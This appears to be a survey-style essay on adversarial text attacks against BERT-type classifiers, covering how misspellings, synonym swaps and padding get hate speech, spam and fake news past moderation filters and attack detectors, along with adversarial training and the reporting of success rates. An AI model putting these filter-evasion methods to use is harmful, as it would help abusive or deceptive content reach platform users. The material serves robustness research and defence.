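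Fake news has to persuade as well as inform. In *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023) imagine a foreign actor who wants to cause panic with the headline "Radioactive dust approaching after fire in a Ukrainian power plant!" If a filter blocks it, the attacker can try replacing "approaching" with "coming", a swap that would be valid by almost any standard.

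An attack that actually succeeded in their tests is less clear-cut. BERT-Attack tried 26 versions of a sentence that began "Despite the hysteria of the left", and fooled a propaganda detector by changing "Despite" to "Given". Przybyła and colleagues consider this a small change in meaning, but it reverses the connection between the two halves of the sentence. The propaganda label is probably still correct, because "hysteria" is loaded language.

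Their benchmark, BODEGA, also scores attacks on how many characters they preserve, which doesn't matter to this attacker because readers of fake news never see the original. As Przybyła and colleagues explain in their later work on TREPAT, a successful attack's score is its similarity in meaning multiplied by its similarity in characters. A good rewrite that scores 0.9 for meaning and 0.5 for characters gets 0.45, while a misleading word swap that scores 0.6 and 0.9 gets 0.54.

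### The argument against requiring subtle changes

The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) held that a practical attack on text must be imperceptible and preserve both grammar and meaning. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) disagree in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, arguing that an attacker wants to get past a filter and convey the malicious meaning, and is free to change everything else.

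They therefore rank the attack's success rate, the survival of the malicious meaning and the number of queries above small changes and good writing. They also let the attacker see only the filter's decisions, since a platform would not normally reveal confidence scores. Of the eleven earlier attack papers they reviewed, only three included a task such as detecting fake news or hate speech. The others used tasks such as classifying sentiment or news topics.

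Chen and colleagues then built a benchmark of ten datasets covering unreliable news, fake reviews, abusive language, spam and leaks of sensitive information. Their attack, ROCKET, misspells words and adds harmless ones, as some people do to evade filters. They show only five social media posts as direct evidence of this practice, but they also cite a study of illicit online advertising in which real attackers used simple tricks.

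The table shows results for BERT on tweets with hateful or offensive language. It includes DeepWordBug, another misspelling attack, in its stronger setting. For the last column, three annotators per text rated how well abusive texts from two datasets had kept their malicious meaning, from 0 (not at all) to 2 (perfectly).

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Malicious meaning kept (0 to 2) |
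|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 10.4% | 78 | 0.87 |
| PWWS | 9.9% | 107 | 0.94 |
| PSO | 66.9% | 233 | 0.69 |
| BERT-Attack | 56.8% | 139 | 0.35 |
| DeepWordBug | 85.4% | 22 | 1.03 |
| ROCKET | 72.4% | 19 | 1.98 |

These results are good evidence that validity matters even to an attacker who doesn't care about style. BERT-Attack succeeded more often than ROCKET on five of the ten datasets, but most of the abusive texts it altered were no longer abusive, so an attacker would have no reason to post them.

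TextFooler's success rate was low partly because the test hid the confidence scores it relies on. Some filters were also very hard to fool. On the two spam datasets, no attack succeeded more than 6.5% of the time.

ROCKET's results on abusive language are less realistic than they look. The attack added 180 copies of the word "peace" to each text, although the tweets averaged 14 words. The added text is about 1,080 characters long, well over the 280-character limit for an ordinary tweet, and a simple rule against repetition would block it. Even if readers would tolerate the change, a real attacker must work within the platform's limits.

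The padding also lowered perplexity, an automatic measure of text quality, by about 98%, which would normally mean the text had become much more fluent. Chen and colleagues suggest that ROCKET's output resembles the informal text that language models train on, but repetition is a simpler explanation, because a model can easily predict the next "peace" after dozens of others.

Chen and colleagues accept that spam and fake news get a better response when the text is fluent and natural. They give up fluency and naturalness only when these conflict with the attacker's main goals.

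### When a person has to be fooled

Dyrmishi and colleagues take nearly the opposite position. They argue that malicious text is meant for people, so it has to get past human judgement as well as the filter. A hateful message that nobody recognises as hateful does no harm, and an awkward phishing email makes its recipient suspicious. In one of their examples, an attack on a fake news story produced the name "Donald Hobo". They conclude that text that people misread or distrust is not a relevant threat, at least for systems that interact with people.

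Both sides require the malicious meaning to survive, so they agree about text that people misread. They disagree about text that people understand but find odd, because they assume different systems. Chen and colleagues assume a filter that decides by itself whether a message appears, and readers who only have to understand it. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026) uses a similar threat model for current automated moderation. Dyrmishi and colleagues assume a reader whom the attacker must deceive, so their argument is strong for phishing and fake news but weak for insults.

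Human moderators do not necessarily make natural wording important. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) describes a website where one program classifies posts, another checks for signs of an attack, and a moderator reviews any post the second program flags. If a hateful post gets past both programs, the moderator never sees it, so strange wording matters mainly because software might detect it.

Chen and colleagues tested one such detector, which checks for words that are unusually rare compared with their synonyms. On the hateful and offensive tweets, it flagged 86% of TextFooler's successful examples but only 30% of ROCKET's. ROCKET's text would look much stranger to a person, but in ways the detector wasn't designed to catch.

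Even when an attack must fool a reader, a suspicious text can still be a threat. Participants in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study suspected about 60% of the altered texts, but they knew that a computer had altered some of the texts they saw and were asked to judge each one. People skimming their messages would probably notice less. A phishing campaign can also succeed even if only a few recipients trust the email.

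Tonni and colleagues treat suspicion as a matter of degree. In one of their examples, a misspelling attack changes "graced" to "gaced", which looks like an ordinary typing error. TextFooler changes "american teen comedies" in the same review to "usa childish comedies", which is much harder to mistake for human error. They also built a model that predicts how suspicious a text seems, and showed that attacks can use it to produce less suspicious text.

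### Security failures and failures of understanding

If a message gets past a spam filter and the recipient still understands the offer, the filter has failed as a security measure, even if the message would fail every test of grammar and similarity. But the failure is weak evidence about whether the filter understands synonyms, since it may not recognise a misspelled word.

A test of understanding needs stricter constraints. To find out whether a classifier treats "movie" and "film" as equivalent, a researcher has to swap one for the other without changing the correct answer. An error on a valid swap reveals a flaw in the model even if nobody would benefit from exploiting it.

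Chen and colleagues recommend keeping these purposes apart. Gilmer and colleagues similarly propose that researchers working on images either study realistic attackers or present work on small changes as a contribution to machine learning instead of security. A security test should use a real task and limit the attacker to the information and number of queries that a real attacker would have. Someone testing their own model's understanding can let the search use the model's confidence scores and internal workings, and run it for as long as it finds useful errors.

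Prompts meant to make a chatbot produce forbidden output have no original meaning to preserve, so the validity objection does not apply to them.

Using the wrong test can make a system look much safer than it is. Misspellings fooled Chen and colleagues' hate speech classifier on most of the texts, but someone who tested it only with TextFooler would see a 10.4% attack success rate and might consider it fairly robust. TFAdjusted's low success rates are even weaker evidence of security, because a spammer has no reason to accept its limits on grammar and word choice.

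## What do invalid examples do to adversarial training and robustness scores?

A model that trains on invalid examples can learn wrong labels, and a success rate that counts them overstates how often the model was wrong. The evidence on training is mixed, because invalid examples usually do little harm to a model's ordinary accuracy. The damage is clearest in tests of whether the model still reacts to a real change in meaning, but researchers seldom run these tests.

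### How a wrong label gets into the training data

In adversarial training, developers run an attack on a model's training texts, give each altered text the label of its original, and train the model on both. A more thorough version generates new examples throughout training and solves

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' \in S(x)} L(f_\theta(x'), y)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $S(x)$ is the set of permitted rewordings, and the loss $L$ is high when the model gives the label $y$ a low probability. The inner step finds the rewording on which the model does worst, and the outer step adjusts the model to do better on it.

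Adversarial training keeps the original label $y$ even when a rewording changes the meaning. Suppose the permitted rewordings of "the best film of the year" include "the finest film of the year" and "the worst film of the year", and the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.60 for the first and 0.02 for the second. The usual loss, $-\log p$, is 0.51 for the first and 3.91 for the second. The search therefore picks "worst", and training pushes the model to classify it as positive. The model can do that only by becoming less sensitive to the difference between "best" and "worst". This push is stronger when the model had confidently classified the "worst" version as negative.

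Adversarial training can mislabel the text that real attacks produce. Morris and colleagues show an attempt in which TextFooler changed "beautifully articulated portrayals" to "terribly jointed portrayals". Adversarial training would still label the result positive, although the phrase is now negative.

Most invalid examples do less harm than this, because a review can lose some of its meaning but keep its sentiment. In human checks of TextFooler on short film reviews, between 69% and 92% of the examples kept their label.

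### More examples or better ones

Morris and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples made under tighter constraints are better training data. From 9,595 short film reviews, TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples and TFAdjusted, their version with tighter constraints, produced 825. They added each set to a copy of the original training data and trained BERT on the combined data for ten epochs (full passes over the data), using five random seeds for each set.

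Adding TextFooler's examples to the training set slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews, while adding TFAdjusted's slightly raised it. Neither set significantly changed the new models' robustness to either attack. If the results of the human checks apply here, roughly 600 to 2,300 of TextFooler's examples had a wrong label, or 3% to 13% of the enlarged training set, so a small loss of accuracy is unsurprising. But the experiment can't separate the effect of quality from that of quantity, because TextFooler's set was nine times as large as TFAdjusted's. Training on 825 randomly chosen TextFooler examples would have been a useful control.

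Jin and colleagues had reported that BERT's accuracy under attack rose after training on TextFooler's examples, from 11.5% to 18.7% on the same kind of reviews and from 4.0% to 8.3% on SNLI. Morris and colleagues saw large differences between random seeds and between epochs, and suggest that Jin and colleagues may have trained one model per dataset and happened to get a good one. Even if the gain is real, the attack still fools the trained model on most reviews.

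Later results suggest that adversarial training can work, but that it is unreliable when developers generate the examples only once. Hauser and colleagues tested several methods against the TextFooler attack, and the table shows the attack's success rate.

| How they trained BERT | AG News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| TextFooler examples added once | 56.2% | 95.1% |
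| New adversarial examples throughout training | 34.5% | 59.5% |
| Random word substitutions | 52.4% | 29.8% |
| Random substitutions, plus a vote | 3.9% | 4.4% |

Adding adversarial examples to the training data only once helped on AG News but not on Yelp. Hauser and colleagues suspect that the Yelp examples were weak training data because Yelp is so easy to attack. On Yelp, 26% of the examples changed only one or two words, compared with 11% on AG News. Generating new examples throughout training helped on both datasets but took 160 hours on AG News, compared with 19 minutes for ordinary training. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* reports that this method made its attack less successful but gradually lowered accuracy on unaltered IMDB reviews.

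### Random substitutions and a vote

The last two rows of the table are Hauser and colleagues' own defence, which has two steps. During training, they find the 40% of words that matter most to the model and replace each with a random counter-fitted neighbour whose cosine similarity is above a threshold, usually 0.5. Attacks tend to use the less similar neighbours, so the defence favours those too, choosing a neighbour $v_i$ of the word $w$ with probability

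$$p(v_i) = \frac{1 - \cos(w, v_i)}{\sum_j \left(1 - \cos(w, v_j)\right)}$$

If a word has three neighbours with similarities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the defence picks them 11%, 33% and 56% of the time.

The second step happens when the model classifies a text. The defence makes eight copies of it, replaces a random 40% of the words in each (excluding function words), and adds up the model's scores for each label across the copies. An adversarial example often depends on a few particular words, so changing many words at random tends to restore the correct answer.

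Together the steps brought every attack's success rate below 5%, and accuracy on unaltered texts fell by less than one percentage point. That is an excellent result, but it slightly overstates what the steps achieved, because only TextFooler was run as published. The other three attacks had an added rule on word similarity, which by itself had already made them far less successful.

More importantly, Hauser and colleagues ran the attacks against the model alone, then checked whether the vote corrected the successful examples. A real attacker would query the whole system and keep searching whenever the vote gave the right answer. Hauser and colleagues expect such an attack to remain difficult, but did not test this.

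### Robustness or familiarity

Much of the improvement from training probably comes from the model seeing more of the rare words that attacks use. On AG News, the words that TextFooler replaced had appeared a median of 736 times in the training data, and their replacements 18 times. On Yelp, the figures were 4,240 and 19. A model can easily misjudge a word it has rarely seen, and training on random substitutions exposes it to thousands of such words in texts labeled with the correct topic or sentiment.

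Familiarity is useful if the swaps are valid, because a model that has learned a rare synonym has improved. But raters rejected most of the swaps TextFooler made at the 0.5 threshold, and the defence replaces up to 40% of a text's words at once. Hauser and colleagues admit it is debatable whether such a text is still a valid input, but argue that the defence needs this freedom only because the attacks have it.

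Their results with tighter thresholds are better evidence of robustness. When they required a word similarity of 0.8 and a sentence similarity of 0.90, training with random substitutions lowered the attack's success from 7.5% to 4.5% on AG News and from 11.1% to 2.9% on Yelp. Even in these tests, the defence used the attack's word threshold, which a defender would not normally know.

A model can also give the correct answer for the wrong reason. *Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?* (2022) describes a model that labels a review correctly before and after an attack, but relies on "clever" in the original and on the neutral word "cinema" in the altered version. Such a model does well on the attack it was trained against but fails on another adversarial example.

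Adversarial training on one kind of attack also protects poorly against different kinds. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found that training on word swaps chosen with the model's gradients helped against several kinds of swap, but not reliably against inserted content. Training on paraphrases gave weak and inconsistent gains, and sometimes made models less robust.

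### Do unrealistic examples protect against realistic ones?

Misspellings are quicker to generate than synonym swaps, so adversarial training would be faster if training on misspellings protected against both. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues tested this on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022). They trained it for one epoch on ordinary texts and four on adversarial examples, from either TextFooler or the misspelling attack DeepWordBug. The table shows the model's accuracy under attack.

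| Texts | Attack | Ordinary training | Trained on misspellings | Trained on TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | TextFooler | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Film reviews | PWWS | 12.2% | 19.6% | 27.5% |
| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| Offensive tweets | PWWS | 18.5% | 28.0% | 45.0% |
| AG News | TextFooler | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| AG News | PWWS | 32.4% | 39.9% | 45.7% |

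Training on misspellings helped a little, but training on TextFooler's examples helped more in every case. Extending the misspelling training to as many as 20 epochs did not close the gap. Dyrmishi and colleagues think this is because the misspelled texts cluster in a small part of the model's internal representation, while TextFooler's are more spread out.

The study calls TextFooler and PWWS realistic because synonym attacks are supposed to satisfy all four of Morris and colleagues' constraints, though in practice they often don't. As a check, the researchers ran a spelling corrector, which removed 87.4% of DeepWordBug's successful examples and only 7.3% of TextFooler's. This shows that software can repair misspellings, but it doesn't show that TextFooler's texts are valid. The results therefore support only the conclusion that training on synonym swaps protects against synonym swaps better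 than training on misspellings does. They don't settle whether invalid examples protect a model against valid ones. Morris and colleagues came closer to testing that when they attacked their TextFooler-trained models with TFAdjusted, and they found no significant benefit.

### When the meaning changes and the prediction does not

*Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models* (2018) recommends testing an adversarially trained model on both adversarial and ordinary inputs. Neither test would reveal that a model had learned to ignore the difference between "best" and "worst", because a model scores higher on the adversarial test by ignoring such differences, and ordinary test sets contain few pairs of texts that differ by one decisive word.

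Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, measured this directly. They call the usual adversarial example "fickle" and the opposite kind, which exploits what Jia and Liang called overstability, "obstinate". If $\mathcal{O}(x)$ is the correct label, an obstinate example $\tilde{x}$ satisfies

$$f(\tilde{x}) = f(x) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathcal{O}(\tilde{x}) \neq \mathcal{O}(x)$$

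BERT correctly classified two questions about the difference between analog and digital systems as duplicates. It still classified them as duplicates, with 97.6% confidence, when one question had "sameness" in place of "difference".

BERT was trained with SAFER's method, which replaces words with random synonyms during training, and then attacked with synonyms and with single antonyms. An antonym attack succeeds if the prediction stays the same. These are the results on MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another.

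| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Synonym attack succeeds | Antonym attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| A2T (adversarial training) | 84.4% | 21.7% | 56.5% |
| SAFER | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| Balanced | 84.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% |

SAFER made BERT much more robust to synonym substitutions but somewhat worse at detecting antonyms, and it hardly changed ordinary accuracy. With RoBERTa, the success rate of antonym attacks rose more, from 55.9% to 67.2%. SAFER would look like a clear improvement if only accuracy and synonym robustness were measured.

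The paper concludes that standard adversarial training may make models more obstinate, but the A2T results give little support for this. A2T barely changed the success rate of antonym attacks on MNLI, and on duplicate questions it lowered the rate against BERT from 44.9% to 36.3%. The trade-off seems to come mainly from SAFER's broad random substitutions. Hauser and colleagues' defence also uses random substitutions and could easily have the same side effect, but they did not test for it.

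Some of the antonym examples are also invalid, because replacing a word with its antonym doesn't always change the correct label. Chen and colleagues give the example "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun". Replacing "great" with "bad" leaves the suggestion to go out intact, so a model that keeps its answer is right. The 57.5% is therefore probably too high, but the comparison between training methods is still informative.

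Their remedy trains on both kinds of example. It pulls the model's internal representation of a text towards the synonym version $\tilde{x}_f$ and pushes it away from the antonym version $\tilde{x}_o$, by adding the penalty

$$\max\left(0,\; d(x, \tilde{x}_f) + m - d(x, \tilde{x}_o)\right)$$

where $d$ is a distance and $m$ is the margin by which the antonym version should be further away. With a margin of 1, a synonym version at distance 0.1 and an antonym version at 0.3 give a penalty of 0.8. This cut antonym success to 34.3%, but it gave up more than half of SAFER's protection against synonyms.

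### One attack, many success rates

An attack's success rate can vary widely depending on what counts as a success and which total the researcher divides by. Suppose a model classifies 800 of 1,000 texts correctly, and an attack alters 600 of those so that the model gets them wrong. Readers find that 360 of the altered texts still fit their original label, and that 90 of those 360 also kept their meaning and grammar.

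| What counts as a success | Number | Share of the 800 | Share of all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any changed prediction | 600 | 75% | 60% |
| Label preserved | 360 | 45% | 36% |
| Label, meaning and grammar preserved | 90 | 11% | 9% |

Counting every wrong answer after the attack, including the 200 texts the model got wrong before the attack, would give 80%. All of these figures come from the same experiment.

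*Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) calculates the attack success rate by dividing the number of successful attacks by the size of the whole test set, which makes weak models look robust. If a model gets 60% of texts right and the attack breaks every one of those, the success rate is 60%. If a better model gets 95% right and the attack breaks only two thirds of those, the rate is 63%, so the better model looks less robust.

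Jin and colleagues' written definition of success rate is also ambiguous. They divide wrong predictions by "the total number of adversarial examples", which could mean either denominator. But they report a success rate of 95.8% for an older model whose accuracy on SNLI fell from 84.3% to 3.5%. That rate equals $(84.3 - 3.5)/84.3$, so the denominator is the number of examples the model classified correctly before the attack.

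Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two success rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities. Comparing rates with different rules is like comparing one drug's three-year survival rate with another's two-year rate, and a larger sample doesn't help. They write about attacks on chatbots, but the argument applies equally well here. For a reader to interpret a success rate, a paper needs to disclose:

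- how many texts the researchers sampled, how many the model first got right, and what they did with refusals
- every constraint and threshold, and whether the attack applied them during the search or afterwards
- the limit on queries, and how many attempts counted as one
- how many of the final successes people accepted, and the exact question they answered
- for a defence, the result without it, and whether the attacker faced the complete system.

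### Do recent papers report enough?

Recent papers usually disclose the attack's settings, but they rarely combine success and validity in one figure. *LBA*, one of the better cases, reports its sample of 500 texts per dataset and its query limits, and has both GPT-4o and people label the altered texts. With 50 queries per film review, the attack succeeded against BERT on 90.7% of reviews, but GPT-4o gave only 66.2% of the altered reviews their original label. The paper doesn't report a label-preserving success rate, but multiplying the two figures gives about 60%. That may be slightly low, because GPT-4o also mislabelled 8.5% of the unaltered reviews.

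Ten volunteers gave similar answers for film reviews (70.4%) and much better answers for the longer IMDB reviews (90.6%). The paper presents this as confirmation that the attack preserves meaning, but the volunteers judged only sentiment.

Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025), in *destroR*, tested adversarial training on sentiment classifiers for Bangla. They define the success rate as the share of originally correct predictions that the attack changes. In the abstract, they say their defence "measurably recovers robustness", but their main results cover only models that had already had adversarial training. Even with the most effective training method, the BAE attack succeeded 51.7% of the time on average over five models and four datasets. Without matching figures for undefended models, we can't tell how much the training helped. They acknowledge this gap, along with their use of a single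 random seed and the lack of any human check on meaning.

Other papers rely on automatic similarity scores. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) uses the encoder all-mpnet-base-v2, citing its high correlation with human judgements, although Chiang and Lee had found it to be a poor filter for synonym attacks. *PivotAttack* (2026) also uses automatic similarity, and reports excluding inputs the language models refused to answer. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) acknowledges that relying only on similarity between vectors may be a flaw. One of its swaps replaces "Congress" with "Senate", which keeps a news item's topic but changes the facts.

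*SPARTA* (2025) was more careful, using 310 hand-labelled pairs of original and altered prompts to choose an automatic judge of whether a paraphrase is valid. The best set-up had an F1 score of 0.749, which combines the share of accepted pairs that are valid with the share of valid pairs that the judge accepts. The judge still makes many errors, but the score tells readers roughly how far to trust the resulting success rates.
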